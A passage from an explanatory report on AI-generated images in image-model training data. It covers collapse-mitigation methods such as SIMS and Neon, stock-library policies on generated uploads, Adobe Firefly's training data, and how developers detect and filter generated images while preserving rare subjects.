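Another approach trains on generated images only to learn what to avoid. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* describes a method called SIMS. The developer generates images from a finished model, then briefly fine-tunes a copy of the model on them, which makes the copy worse. At each sampling step, the software runs both networks and moves away from the copy's estimate:

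s = (1 + ω)·s_model − ω·s_copy

Here s is a network's score estimate. The difference between the two networks' estimates shows which way the model drifts when it trains on its own output. The formula moves in the opposite direction, and ω sets how far. On CIFAR-10 this cut FID from 1.97 to 1.41, but each image took twice as many network evaluations.

SIMS also worked when a limited number of generated images were hidden among the real ones. The team mixed unlabelled output from an earlier model into the real data, trained a second model on the mixture and applied SIMS. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 real images, the second model had a better FID than the earlier one, which had trained only on real images, as long as the mixture held fewer than 30,000 generated images, or about 38% of the total. With 70,000 face photographs, the limit was about 15,000, or about 18% of the total. The team still recommends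 watermarks and detection to keep the generated share low.

This image test covered a single update. The 100-round test used points in a plane, drawn from one bell curve, with 1,000 real points in every training set. When 125 generated points were added to them in each round, the final error was about the same as the first model's, compared with 1.7 times as large under ordinary training. With 1,000 generated points, the final error was 1.2 times the first model's, compared with 6.7 times under ordinary training.

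Cai and colleagues found SIMS unstable over five rounds on images, but they built each round's correction on the previous round's corrected model. The original test trained a new base model every round, so both results may be right.

An idealised calculation shows what this method could do for a rare subject. If the model draws otterhounds at r times their true frequency p, a copy trained on its output would draw them at r²p. Moving away from the copy then gives a target frequency of

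(rp)^(1+ω) / (r²p)^ω = p · r^(1−ω)

At ω = 1 the breed returns to its true frequency, and a larger ω makes it too common. Real samplers would miss this target somewhat, as they do with guidance. The method might restore subjects that are fading, but it could not recover the otterhound if the model never drew one, because r would be zero and there would be nothing to amplify.

The SIMS paper shows that the method can shift how often a group appears. Fine-tuning the copy on generated faces that were 70% male raised the share of women in the corrected output from 50% to 68%. Image quality improved for both men and women. Shifting the output towards a rare subject in the same way would need a classifier that reliably recognises that subject.

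Alemohammad, Wang and Baraniuk (2025), in *Neon*, applied the reversal once to the network's weights. They fine-tuned the model briefly on its own output and then moved the weights in the opposite direction:

θ_Neon = (1 + w)·θ_model − w·θ_copy

This doesn't increase the computation needed to generate an image, and the developer doesn't need the original training data. On 64-by-64-pixel faces, FID fell from 2.39 to 1.12 with 18,000 generated images and less than 1% extra training. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 1.78 to 1.38 with 6,000.

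On CIFAR-10, recall rose with w until near the value that gave the best FID, then fell, while precision fell throughout. Alemohammad and colleagues interpret this as probability moving from overrepresented to underrepresented kinds of image. Recall is relevant here because it measures how much of the variety in real images the model covers, though it could miss a subject as rare as the otterhound.

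According to the theory, the method should work when the sampler favours likely images, as most do. Fine-tuning a model on its own output then moves it further towards those images, so reversing the change helps. With a sampler that favours unlikely images, the same reversal would make the model worse. Using a different generator's output also helped, though less than using the model's own, and artificially corrupted photographs did not help.

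### Who has to know which images are generated?

Most of these methods don't need a label on every image, which is their main advantage for developers who collect images from the web. The table shows what each method requires.

| Method | Must the developer know which images are generated? | What else it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulation | No | All the old data, and more computing power each round |
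| Random sample of the accumulated pool | No | All the old data |
| Latent space filtering | Only at the start | A set known to be real, with classes or clusters |
| SIMS | No, up to a limit | Two networks at every sampling step |
| Neon | No | The finished model and a sampler that favours likely images |
| Real images chosen to protect certain subjects | Yes | Real images of each subject, and a list of subjects |

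SIMS and Neon train on images that the developer generates for that purpose. Neither method requires a sorted training set.

### Synthetic images made on purpose

Some developers deliberately add synthetic images, which may be drawn by a conventional program or generated by an image model. A typesetting program that puts a rare Chinese character on a poster takes the shape from a font, so the character is correct however seldom it appears in photographs. Charts and diagrams drawn by a program have the same advantage. An image model draws what it has learned, so it is least reliable on subjects that were rare in its training data.

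Alibaba introduced synthetic data only at a later stage of training Qwen-Image, its 2025 image generator. That data is text rendered by software, not pictures from another image model. It can add examples of a rare character without passing on another generator's errors, but the backgrounds and lettering may look less natural than those in photographs.

Mage-Flow's developers make synthetic examples of rare concepts as well as text for the 2026 generator. Rare concepts, such as otterhounds, are harder because they can't be rendered from a font as text can. Examples from another image model help only as far as that model can draw the subject, as Stable Diffusion's titi images illustrate.

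If generated images are added only at a later stage, as LongCat-Image's developers also do, the model has already learned from real pictures. But the later training sets are much smaller, so a gap in them can matter more. Using human-checked images in a single late stage is much less risky than the small fine-tuning loops that collapsed so quickly, provided the checkers can tell a correct otterhound from a generic shaggy dog.

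## What do stock libraries do about AI-generated images?

Getty Images, its sister site iStock, Shutterstock and Stocksy refuse AI-generated images from contributors, while Adobe Stock and Freepik accept them with a label. The libraries that refuse them give mainly legal and commercial reasons. Adobe has trained its own image generator on some of the generated images its contributors uploaded.

A stock library licenses pictures to publishers, advertisers and designers and pays the contributors who upload them. Each picture comes with a title and keywords. A picture of a recognisable person or property usually also needs a release, which is a signed permission for commercial use. Libraries now supply training data because developers need pictures with descriptions, and those who want to avoid copyright lawsuits also need clear rights.

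Adobe trains Firefly, its image generator, largely on Adobe Stock. Shutterstock sells datasets for training AI and advertises their cleared rights and documented origins. Bria, an Israeli company, trains its generators only on pictures it has licensed. Intel Capital's *Bria Secures $40M in Series B to Drive Fair Gen AI Usage*, an investor's announcement, names Getty, Alamy, Envato, Freepik and Depositphotos among Bria's more than 30 suppliers. A library's rules therefore affect what several image generators learn from.

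### The rules for contributors

| Library | Generated images from contributors | What contributors must declare or guarantee | How the library checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe Stock | Accepted | A label on each generated file, and the right to license it | Moderators, classifiers and reports from users |
| Freepik (now Magnific) | Accepted | A label, and usually the model used | Review, with possible rejection of unlabelled files |
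| Getty Images and iStock | Refused | Original work and ownership of the copyright | Review of sample work from new contributors |
| Shutterstock | Refused | Ownership that the contributor can prove | Can't verify which model made most generated images |
| Stocksy | Refused | Ownership of the copyright | Editors inspect files and ask which tools the contributor used |

Adobe's *Generative AI content guidelines*, last updated in June 2026, require contributors to tick one box for every generated file and a second box if the file shows an invented person or property. Contributors can't put the names of artists, real people, fictional characters or government agencies in prompts, titles or keywords, or suggest that a picture shows a real news event. Adobe allows at most three similar versions of an image and treats larger batches as spam.

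Adobe's rule for edited photographs depends on the main subject. Contributors must label a photograph as generated if they used Photoshop's generative tools to add an animal or recolour the main subject, but not if they used them to extend the background or remove a distracting passer-by. Some unlabelled photographs in Adobe Stock therefore contain generated areas, and a developer who excluded every labelled file would still train on them.

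Adobe used to make generated images easier to pick out by requiring contributors to file them all as illustrations, even if they looked like photographs, and to put "generative AI" in the title. Contributors now file realistic ones as photographs, and Adobe's *Submit generative AI content* tells them to leave the phrase out of titles. Engineers can no longer find generated images by file type or title, so the box contributors tick to declare them matters more.

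In September 2024, Adobe (2024) announced that it had tripled its moderation team and was using new software to check submissions and audit older files. As a result of the audit, it reclassified or removed more than 100,000 files. That number is small compared with the 57 million labelled generated images the library held in April 2024, but Adobe didn't say how many of the files had the wrong label. The company also added a button for reporting pictures that misuse an artist's name or may infringe someone's rights.

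Some generated images still get through without a label. In *Images are overwhelmingly AI generated* (2025), a thread on Adobe's customer forum, one customer complained in April 2026 that many obviously generated pictures passed the site's filter because their contributors hadn't labelled them. Others had noticed generated pictures converted into vector drawings. Adobe may also mistake human-made work for generated images. In *Illustrations marked as AI-generated but they are not* (2025), a contributor reported that Adobe had rejected illustrations for a "missing AI flag" although they were made without AI tools. These are individual complaints, so they don't show how common either problem is.

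Freepik, which renamed itself Magnific in April 2026, asks for more detail. Magnific's *AI generated resources* requires contributors to label layered Photoshop files and vector drawings that contain any generated element. Magnific refuses malformed pictures and close copies of earlier ones. Freepik's *The importance of adding the “Created with AI” keyword* tells contributors to choose the model they used from a list and provides a box for the prompt. They can leave both out if the model isn't on the list. By contrast, Adobe didn't ask which tool made a picture when Bloomberg looked into its rules in 2024.

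Recording which model generated each image could help protect rare subjects, because generators differ in what they draw badly. If a developer knew that one generator turned every otterhound into a generic shaggy dog, it could discard that generator's dog images and keep the others. With only a "generated" label, it would have to keep or discard all the generated dog images.

Getty Images refuses files created or modified by generative models, naming Stable Diffusion, DALL-E, Midjourney and Firefly as examples, but allows limited retouching with AI tools. Applicants upload six samples made without AI, which staff review. Getty introduced the ban in September 2022 and singled out Firefly a year later, according to PetaPixel's *Getty Specifically Calls Out Adobe Firefly in Its Latest Rejection of AI* (2023). At first, Getty reportedly relied on users to report forbidden pictures. According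 to Creative Bloq, Getty was also working on an automatic filter with the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a group that develops signed metadata for images.

Stocksy, a smaller library, goes further and bars contributors from using a generative tool even to remove a logo, and from photographing a room with a generated picture on the wall. Its editors look for signs of manipulation at full magnification and then ask the contributor about them. Stocksy acknowledges that detection software and human review can both make mistakes, and that ordinary editing can leave the same signs.

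MotionElements takes a middle course by keeping generated and non-generated work in separate accounts. Under its *Policy on AI-generated content and contributor accounts*, contributors can't upload generated files to a traditional account or withdraw a declaration that a file is generated.

### How generated images came to fill half of Adobe Stock

Generated images rose from 2.5% of Adobe Stock to nearly half in two years. The best-known counts come from Robert Kneschke, a German stock photographer who tracks the collection on a blog. PetaPixel's *Almost Half of the Images on Adobe Stock Are AI-Generated* (2025) reported them, and Personal View's *AI Flood on Adobe Stock* gives the exact share for 8 April 2025. The April 2024 figures come from a Bloomberg investigation, which The Star also ran as *Adobe’s ‘ethical’ Firefly AI was trained on Midjourney images* (2024). A volunteer on Adobe's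 forum posted the October 2025 figures in *Decrease in weekly limits and asset uploads* (2025) and in the thread about generated images overwhelming the library.

| Date | Generated images | Share of the collection | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 8.5 million | 2.5% | Kneschke |
| April 2024 | 57 million | 14% | Bloomberg |
| April 2025 | 313 million | 47.85% | Kneschke |
| October 2025 | Nearly 400 million | About 48% | Forum volunteer |

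Adobe disputed Kneschke's percentage, but the statement that PetaPixel quoted doesn't include another one.

Almost all the growth between Kneschke's two counts came from generated images. If the 8.5 million generated images in May 2023 were 2.5% of the collection, it also held about 330 million other images. By April 2025 it held 342 million others. Allowing for removals and rounding, the collection had therefore gained roughly 10 million other images and more than 300 million generated ones. A training set drawn at random from the whole collection in 2025 would have been almost half generated images.

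In January and February 2025, Adobe Stock accepted more than 29 million generated images a month. Kneschke reported that contributors' waiting times sometimes grew from a few days to more than two months. Many photographers also found that Adobe was rejecting far more of their work, most often because the collection already held similar pictures. One forum user said their acceptance rate had fallen from 95% to 20% or less.

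On 20 May 2025, Adobe (2025) introduced weekly submission limits to maintain the "strength and quality" of the collection. Each contributor's limit depends on the account's performance and approval rate, according to an email that a contributor posted in *Message about the upload limit* (2025). Adobe doesn't publish the limits. By October, one contributor's limit had dropped from 300 files to 100 and then to 22. A forum volunteer linked the restrictions to buyers who were tired of searching through poor and nearly identical pictures.

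The limits may have slowed the growth. Based on the two counts, Adobe Stock gained fewer than 90 million generated images between April and October 2025, or under 15 million a month, about half the rate at the start of the year. But the comparison is rough. The volunteer also counted more than 434 million other files, and photographers are unlikely to have added about 90 million of those in six months, so that total probably includes videos and other material that Kneschke left out.

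The October 2025 figure appears to be the most recent public count. Adobe may have loosened its limits since then, as one contributor thanked it in February 2026 for making them easier. The rules on labels and similar versions still applied in June 2026.

### Generated images in Firefly's training data

Adobe launched a trial version of Firefly in March 2023 and promoted it as "commercially safe" because it was trained mainly on Adobe Stock images rather than pictures scraped from the web. On 12 April 2024, Bloomberg reported that Firefly's training data also included images from Midjourney and other rivals (*Adobe's 'Ethical' AI Firefly Used Rivals' AI Images for Training*, Bloomberg Government, 2024). Adobe told Bloomberg that about 5% of Firefly's training images came from other AI platforms. Contributors had uploaded these images to Adobe Stock for sale.

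Adobe originally planned to leave AI-generated images out of the training data for the commercial version of Firefly. In June 2023 Raúl Cerón, who works with Adobe Stock's contributors, wrote on Discord that this version would have a new training set, "leaving Gen AI content out of it". After Adobe released it in September, Mat Hayward, who also works with the contributors, wrote that generated imagery "enhances our dataset training model" and that Adobe had decided to include it. Adobe discussed the practice in its own chat groups but never made it clear in its presentations and public posts about Firefly's safety.

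According to The Star, Adobe employees had disagreed since Firefly's early days about the ethics and appearance of training on generated images, and some had suggested phasing the images out. One employee said there were no plans to do so. Brian Penny, who had uploaded thousands of generated images, mostly from Midjourney, received a bonus payment from Adobe for training data, but he thought training on generated images was a bad decision.

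Adobe replied that its moderation checked every image for protected material, trademarks, recognisable characters, logos and artists' names. Creative Bloq quoted a critic who said that many of the generated images had artists' names in their metadata, including those of artists suing the developer of Stable Diffusion. If so, Adobe's moderation had missed some artists' names.

Rebecca Tushnet, a copyright scholar at Harvard, told Bloomberg that training on generated images probably didn't make Firefly less commercially safe, but that it did weaken Adobe's claim to be different from its competitors. Another difficulty is that Midjourney's terms forbid using its images to train other AI models, according to The Decoder's *Adobe trained its AI image generator on Midjourney images, but it's complicated*.

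The 5% share is about what Adobe would have got by choosing images from its library without regard to labels. Generated images made up 2.5% of Adobe Stock four months before the commercial release and 14% seven months after it. Adobe may not have chosen images that way, since it doesn't train on everything in the library and also uses pictures from elsewhere. But the 5% figure alone is not evidence that Adobe tried to keep the share low.

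By the earlier estimate, a 5% share would do little harm to rare subjects in a single round. Selection could reduce variety a little further, because contributors upload the pictures they expect to sell, much as the users in Ferbach and colleagues' model kept the ones they liked best. Contributors who publish pictures of unusual subjects because no photographs of them are for sale would increase variety.

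Adobe has continued to pay contributors for generated images. Its 2024 bonus covered generated images that it had used for training. Its fourth payment, on 17 September 2026, also included generated images, but it was for files "considered for training" between June 2025 and June 2026, so it doesn't prove that the images were used to train a finished model. Contributors can't opt out.

Adobe also says that it trains Firefly only on public-domain and licensed content, such as Adobe Stock. A Midjourney image counts as licensed content if a contributor has licensed it to Adobe.

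The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to summarize their training data. In its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), Adobe reports that Firefly Image Model 5 trained on more than a billion images. It also reports that it made synthetic data for training, or had someone make it, using an internal model and Firefly Image Model 5 itself. An earlier version of the model therefore seems to have produced some of the training data for the final one, which would be one round of a self-consuming loop. Adobe doesn't say what share of the training data these images made up or what they were for.

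Contributors' images fall outside that question because contributors made them for sale and not for Adobe. They would count as licensed data, about which Adobe reports only that it has licensing agreements covering images and video. The summary therefore can't be used to update the 5% figure. In July 2026, the AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, gave the summary 72% for transparency overall but only 17% for its section on private data sources, where Adobe Stock belongs (*Adobe Firefly*, 2026).

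Adobe has since extended its use of synthetic data to its video generator. According to its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), Adobe trained Firefly Video Model 2 partly on images and video generated by its own models, including Firefly Image Model 5, and on material that outside suppliers had enhanced or altered with their own models.

### Developers who say they exclude generated images

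Bria and Getty both say that their training sets contain only pictures made by people. Bria's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) reports 479 million licensed images for its Fibo generators and no synthetic data. Getty Images reports the same for its own generator. The two sets are largely or entirely the same, because Getty's generator is now based on a Bria model, Fibo Lite. Getty built its first generator with the chip maker NVIDIA in 2023. In June 2025, iStock announced a replacement developed with Bria.

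Bria uses contracts and records to keep generated images out. According to Bria's *EU AI Act* (2025), suppliers must guarantee that every picture is original and made by a person, keep records of its ownership and accept periodic audits. Bria also links each picture in its catalogue to its origin.

These guarantees depend on the accuracy of the suppliers' labels. Freepik supplies Bria but also accepts generated images, so it has to separate those from human-made ones to give the guarantee honestly. It can do this using its tags, but a generated image that a contributor failed to tag could pass into a set described as wholly human-made. Even 1% of 479 million images would be 4.8 million. Bria hasn't published an estimate of how many untagged generated images there are, and an audit that checked only paperwork would miss them.

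The claim doesn't cover two other parts of the system. Bria's Fibo models use an unmodified image-compression network from Alibaba and an unmodified language model from Hugging Face, and Bria says it can't vouch for their training data. Bria also uses AI models to write captions for its pictures, and the European rules don't count these captions as synthetic data. A captioning model that hadn't been trained on the word "otterhound" would probably describe a photograph of one as a large shaggy dog. The image model would still train on the photograph, but it might not produce an otterhound when a user asked for one.

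Shutterstock builds its datasets from a library that refuses AI-generated uploads, so few generated images should reach its customers unless contributors hide where their pictures came from. The datasets contain photographs, illustrations, vector drawings, video, 3D models and music. Since January 2023, Shutterstock has let artists exclude their work from future datasets.

### Is the aim to prevent model collapse?

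Libraries that refuse generated images mostly do so over ownership concerns. When Getty introduced its ban in 2022, it cited "open questions" about copyright and "unaddressed rights issues", according to Hyperallergic's *Citing Copyright Concerns, Getty Images Bans AI-Generated Content*. Plagiarism Today's *Why Getty Banned AI Images (For Now)* notes that Getty also wanted to protect its customers from later legal trouble.

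Shutterstock's *Content Policy Updates* gives two reasons for objecting to generated images of unknown origin. Shutterstock believes no individual can own a generated image, because the model draws on the work of many artists. The company also can't tell which model made most generated images, so it can't make sure those artists get paid. Shutterstock acknowledges that offering customers its own image generator may look inconsistent, but says it licensed that generator's training data and pays the artists behind it.

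Stocksy contributors agree that they own everything they submit. The US Copyright Office doesn't currently recognise copyright in generated artwork, so a contributor who uploaded it would break that agreement and cause Stocksy to break its own promises to buyers about ownership. Stocksy also worries that a client might lose trust in the library if software flagged a purchased picture as "Made with AI".

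Stocksy says it will update its members if the law changes. This is fairly strong evidence that its policy is motivated by copyright rather than model collapse, because a change in copyright law would not make generated images safer to train on. If Stocksy were worried about collapse, it would also have little reason to forbid photographers to erase a logo with a generative tool, since one repaired patch hardly changes what a model could learn from the picture.

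Buyers also want legal protection. iStock offers $10,000 of automatic legal cover for each image from its generator and advertises that it trained the generator without scraped images. Adobe compensates business customers if someone sues them over an image made with Firefly. A company that makes such promises needs to know who owns its training images, whether or not training on generated images would make its model worse.

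Statements about model quality are scarcer and mixed. Hayward argued that generated images should be included because they improved Adobe's training set. Adobe's description of its submission limits mentions quality, but it means the quality of the collection that customers search. Bria comes closest to raising a concern about model quality. It argues that models trained on scraped data can't keep improving because the best pictures are behind paywalls and training sets stagnate. Its slogan "No scraping. No synthetic data. No gray areas" puts generated images alongside legal risks, and its argument about stagnation is about access to good pictures, not models learning from one another's output.

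A ban adopted for legal reasons can still prevent some of the damage. If Bria's suppliers keep their word, its training images don't pass on the mistakes of earlier generators. Adobe's limit of three similar versions should also reduce the clusters of near-identical pictures that appeared in the loops of Shi and colleagues.

The rules help much less with rare subjects. Getty Images tells contributors that pictures with more universal appeal are more likely to sell, which gives them little reason to photograph rare subjects such as otterhounds. Even a collection made entirely by people can therefore have few images of them. Adobe's Content Missions commission good pictures of some subjects that its library lacks. Adobe presents the missions as a way for contributors to earn more, but they resemble the method that worked in the simulations of Wei and colleagues, which was to add real images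 of the particular subjects at risk.

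## How do developers remove AI-generated images from training sets?

Developers mostly remove generated images by running a detector on every candidate image, and some also discard whole websites where such images are common. Their usual reason is that training on generated images gives a model's output a smooth, artificial look. Only a few mention the danger of models learning from one another's mistakes. Two teams, at Meituan and Krea, report harm from their own experience but give no figures.

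Developers tend to publish one total for everything their filters removed, so it is hard to tell from these pipelines how much of a web crawl is generated. *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes how the developers of an open Chinese generator cut about 5 billion images to 3 billion by deleting duplicates and images that their detector flagged. One of their sources, ReLAION, shrank by 39%. ReLAION is a cleaned-up version of LAION-5B, which came out a few months before Stable Diffusion, so few of its images can be generated, and duplicates and other checks must explain most of the loss. OmniCorpus, a newer collection, shrank by 43%. The extra four points could be generated images or more duplicates. The share of generated images is clearer for Adobe Stock, at nearly half in 2025, but a library that pays for uploads does not represent the web.

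### Sources and dates

Tencent used a detector and a rule based on where images came from to filter AI-generated images out of the training set for HunyuanImage 3.0, a large image generator. According to *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025), the team started with more than 10 billion pictures and deleted small, broken and badly exposed files and exact copies. It then ran detectors for watermarks, logos, collages, heavy text, borders and generated images, and scored pictures for sharpness and beauty. This filtering left fewer than 45% of the original pictures. After adding special collections, such as graphic design and pictures containing text, the team had nearly 5 billion.

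Under the source rule, the team removed everything from any source with a high proportion of generated images, including pictures that the detector had passed. A detector that often misjudges single pictures can still judge a whole website well, because its random mistakes average out. Suppose it flags 90% of generated images and 2% of real ones. If a share g of a site's pictures is generated, the share it flags is

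q = 0.02 + 0.88 · g

A site where the detector flags 55% of the pictures is therefore about 60% generated, and a sample of 1,000 pictures is enough to estimate that share to within about four percentage points. If the developer removed only the flagged pictures, 13% of the site's remaining pictures would still be generated. Dropping the whole site removes those too, but it also discards the 40% of pictures that are real. If the site is a forum for otterhound owners, its real photographs may be among the few of the breed on the web.

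Developers can also avoid the need for a detector by using pictures older than image generators. Aubin and colleagues took 11 million of MONET's images from Common-Catalog, a set of openly licensed Flickr photographs drawn from YFCC100M, which Yahoo released in 2014. The MOSS-Image team also used Common-Catalog and kept 98.6% of the 7.9 million pictures it took, so its detector mistook at most 1.4% of them for generated images.

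The release date of a fixed collection is much more dependable than the date on a single web file. Nobody can add pictures to the collection after its release, while a file's date may only show when somebody copied or edited the picture. But old collections are small and lack recent subjects. YFCC100M contains no building, car or phone that appeared after 2014, and it has about 100 million items, while a large generator trains on billions. The age of a collection matters less for subjects that haven't changed, since a 2010 photograph of an otterhound is as useful as a new one.

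Filtering by source can also remove generated images by accident. Aubin and colleagues dropped 2.4 million images from web domains including Shutterstock, Freepik and Getty to avoid providers with restrictive terms. This removed images from Freepik, which accepts generated images, but also from Getty, which refuses them.

### Labels, signed records and watermarks

Some generated images carry information about their origin, and reading it takes less computation and is more reliable than guessing from the pixels. The simplest form is the label that contributors add at stock libraries, but it usually isn't copied along with the image to another site.

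Developers can filter out some generated images by checking their metadata for an entry that marks them as the output of a trained model. Under the C2PA standard, an image file carries a record of the tools that made or edited it, with a cryptographic signature that reveals later tampering. OpenAI has added these records to images made in ChatGPT since 2024. However, a screenshot doesn't include the record, and many websites strip metadata from uploads.

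SynthID, a watermark from Google DeepMind, makes small changes to an image's pixels that people can't see but a matching detector can find. Google designed it to survive cropping, compression and colour changes. Developers need access to the detector to filter a crawl with SynthID, and they can identify only images from generators that use it.

A readable mark is strong evidence that a picture is generated, but its absence is only weak evidence that the picture is real. If 10% of a crawl is generated and 30% of those images still carry a readable mark, removing the marked images lowers the generated share only to 7.2% (7 of every 97 remaining images). Filtering by marks can also remove too much. A C2PA record may report that a photographer used a generative tool to erase a passer-by, and a developer who discards every such file would lose mostly real photographs.

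China and the European Union have both adopted legal requirements to mark AI-generated images. China's rules, which took effect on 1 September 2025, require a visible label on generated content and a hidden one in the file's metadata, and they require online platforms to check for the hidden one. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark generated images in a machine-readable way, as far as this is technically feasible. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed six more months for generators already on the market. Images made before a generator's deadline will stay unmarked. People who run an open model on their own computers can also remove the marking step.

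### Detectors

For pictures with no usable mark, developers train a classifier to tell generated images from real ones. Krea, a company that makes image tools for designers, has given one of the fullest accounts. Lee, Millon and colleagues, in *Krea 2 Technical Report*, describe how they build their filters in general:

1. Write instructions for a large vision-language model, which can read both pictures and text, telling it what to look for.
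2. Have it label a sample of pictures.
3. Train a small classifier on those labels, using the features of an existing image-recognition network such as DINOv3 or SigLIP 2.
4. Run the small classifier on the whole collection.

In the talk *Training Krea 2*, Lee (2026) said that the company uses this method to find generated images, sometimes after fine-tuning the large model for the task. Lee called the resulting classifier somewhat reliable.

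Developers use the small classifier to save money. Lee put the size of image-training collections at 2 to 10 billion pictures. A large model that took one second per picture would need more than 300 years to check 10 billion pictures on a single processor. A classifier that took a thousandth of a second would need about four months. For the same reason, Lee and colleagues keep any filter that needs a graphics processor below a billion parameters in the first training stage, and they run simple checks on ordinary processors first.

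The small classifier learns the large model's errors along with its correct answers. If the large model mistakes heavily retouched portraits for generated images, the small one will probably do so too, and using the large model to label more pictures won't correct this.

Krea also uses a method that doesn't need a separate classifier for each fault. The team trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts the list of numbers representing an image into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. A vision-language model then named each feature from the pictures that activated it most strongly. The team can use the named features as tags to filter out pictures with visible artifacts. Lee said in the talk that the tags could also help preserve a desired style. The tags can only identify what the underlying network already represents as a feature.

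Other teams differ mainly in how they set the cut-off. *Wan-Image* (2026), from Alibaba, describes a classifier that scores how likely each picture is to be authentic. A separate check detects greasy textures. The team applies basic quality filters in pre-training, where it wants as many pictures as possible, and uses stricter cut-offs later. In *From Corpora to Co-Evolving Capabilities*, also from Alibaba, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) remove a picture from pre-training only when the detector is highly confident that it is generated. A cautious cut-off lets more generated images through but removes fewer real ones.

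Filters for other faults probably catch some generated images as well. *Mage-Flow* (2026) removes unnaturally saturated pictures, and saturated colours were one of the faults that strong guidance produced in the fine-tuning loops. *LPM* (2025) covers a video-restoration model from Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform. Its developers filter out generated images first and later remove pictures with too little fine texture. The texture filter would catch many smooth generated images that the first filter had missed, but also many real pictures of fog or bare walls.

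### Generated images in later training stages

Developers who exclude generated images from pre-training may still use them later. In its *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025), the Chinese company Meituan writes that it excluded all generated images from pre-training and from the middle stage that follows. In the final fine-tuning, it used a mixture of real and generated images, and people checked the generated ones for distortions and an unrealistic look.

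The same team made an exception for rare subjects. It trained LoRA adapters, which are small add-ons to an image model, on its few real examples of unusual styles and combinations. It then used the adapters to generate more examples and added these to the middle stage in a low proportion. This contradicts the introduction, unless the team meant to exclude only generated images from outside. The team reports better results on rare categories without a loss of variety, but gives no figures for either.

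Meituan's team then used a detector in reinforcement learning, where a model generates images, other models score them, and training favours whatever scored well. For each prompt the model produces a group of images, and each image receives the value

A = (R − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

R is the image's score from the reward models, which include the detector and models that score distortion, human preference and text accuracy. Training makes images with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. The detector therefore pushes the model towards images it scores as real, whatever the reason for the score.

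This could make filtering harder for everyone else. A generator trained this way learns to produce images that its own detector misses, and other companies' detectors will miss them too if they rely on similar cues. LongCat-Image's developers haven't reported testing this.

Krea's team keeps generated images out of pre-training but relies on them afterwards. During preference optimisation, the model learns from pairs of images in which one is better, and most pairs include at least one image from the model itself. Lee and colleagues saw variety shrink when they trained a separate model, which expands users' short prompts, on rewards for image quality and for following the user's request. They had to add a reward for variety, and once that reward became too small, the images quickly grew more alike. A model can therefore lose variety after pre-training even if its pre-training set contained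 only real pictures. This fits the finding of Ferbach and colleagues that selection by preference narrows a model's output.

Wang and colleagues include generated images in their training data because their model also learns to edit pictures, which requires examples from before and after an edit. Where such pairs are scarce, they fine-tune existing generators such as Qwen-Image and FLUX.2 on a small set, use them to produce the missing pictures, and filter the results partly by how AI-generated they look.

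Some developers go further and train on another company's output to pick up its abilities cheaply, which is called distillation. *Visual Generation in the New Era*, a 2026 survey by Wu, Yang and colleagues, counts distillation from synthetic data among the drivers of recent progress. The team behind *Z-Image* (2025), another Alibaba generator, refuses to distill from other companies' models and warns of a "closed feedback loop" in which errors build up and data becomes more uniform. Aubin and colleagues later added 5.9 million Z-Image pictures to MONET, so a model trained on MONET also learns Z-Image's mistakes unless its developer uses the tags to remove those pictures.

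### Keeping rare subjects

Filtering billions of images can remove rare subjects along with bad images, so several teams check for gaps and fill them. Lee and colleagues do this between pre-training and fine-tuning. They group the images by similarity, divide those groups into smaller ones, and sample across the groups so that common subjects don't crowd out unusual ones.

A rare subject can still disappear this way if it shares a group with many similar pictures, as an otterhound might with thousands of other shaggy dogs. To prevent this, the team ranked the articles in English Wikipedia with PageRank, which scores a page by the links that lead to it, and kept the top 90%. It removed subjects that can't be shown in a picture, which left about 5 million, and searched its picture captions for each one. While sampling, it gave priority to pictures whose captions mentioned rare subjects. It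 then repeated the search to confirm that no subject had disappeared entirely.

Of the methods these teams describe, this comes closest to a direct check for tail loss, but it has gaps:

- The search finds only what the captions name, so a picture of an otterhound captioned "large shaggy dog" doesn't count.
- A name can match the wrong thing. In the talk, Lee mentioned finding a horse called Barack Obama.
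- A subject that fell from a hundred pictures to one would pass, because the final check looks only for complete disappearance.
- The 10% of articles that the team dropped are the most obscure ones.

The check also covers the training data and not what the model produces. Lee doesn't know how much it helped.

Wang and colleagues look for new pictures rather than only protecting existing ones. They started with more than 100 million entries in Wikidata, a public database of people, places and things. They ranked the entries with PageRank and had a vision-language model judge which were meaningful and widely known, which left about 3 million names. They then searched the web for each name and kept the pictures that a model confirmed as showing the right subject. This produced about 27 million pairs of a picture and a name, or roughly nine for each name. The method keeps only about 3% of the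 entries and favours well-known ones, so a village church would probably be left out.

Neither list of names helps with styles that have no name. The Wan-Image team can search with several example pictures at once, which helps when a composition is hard to describe, and it reorders the results to make them more varied. The Z-Image team uses a map of related concepts to find concepts with too few pictures, and it looks for subjects that its model draws badly.

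The MOSS-Image team, by contrast, removed less. After deleting duplicates and generated images, it applied no further filters to the combined collection and instead described blur and watermarks in the captions. The team based this decision on an experiment with an early, smaller model. One version trained on 1.18 billion ReLAION pictures, and the other on the 43% of them that passed extra checks on size, shape, brightness, saturation, watermarks and similar properties, which did not target generated images.

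| Measure | Without extra filters | With extra filters |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval (following the prompt) | 0.648 | 0.624 |
| OneIG (overall) | 0.436 | 0.348 |
| OneIG (drawing text) | 0.524 | 0.118 |
| Distance from real pictures (lower is better) | 2.41 | 3.22 |

The ability to draw text suffered most, probably because signs, posters and documents often have plain backgrounds or unusual shapes, so filters meant to catch poor photographs removed them. The team trained each version only once, and the distance measure may favour the unfiltered version because the reference pictures also come from LAION. But the drop in text drawing is too large to dismiss, and it shows that a reasonable-looking filter can accidentally remove a skill.

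To train LongCat-Image, Meituan's team used software to render more than 10 million pictures of text, because over 5,000 Chinese characters rarely appear in ordinary pictures. During training, the team measured the model's accuracy on each character and showed it more examples of the ones it got wrong. On a test of 8,105 characters, LongCat-Image drew 70% of the rarest group correctly, compared with 6% for Qwen-Image and 2% for ByteDance's Seedream 4.0. Part of the gain probably came from another change, which lets the model read quoted text one character at a time. The rendered pictures also made the output less attractive, so the team stopped using them before the end of pre-training.

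### Why developers remove generated images

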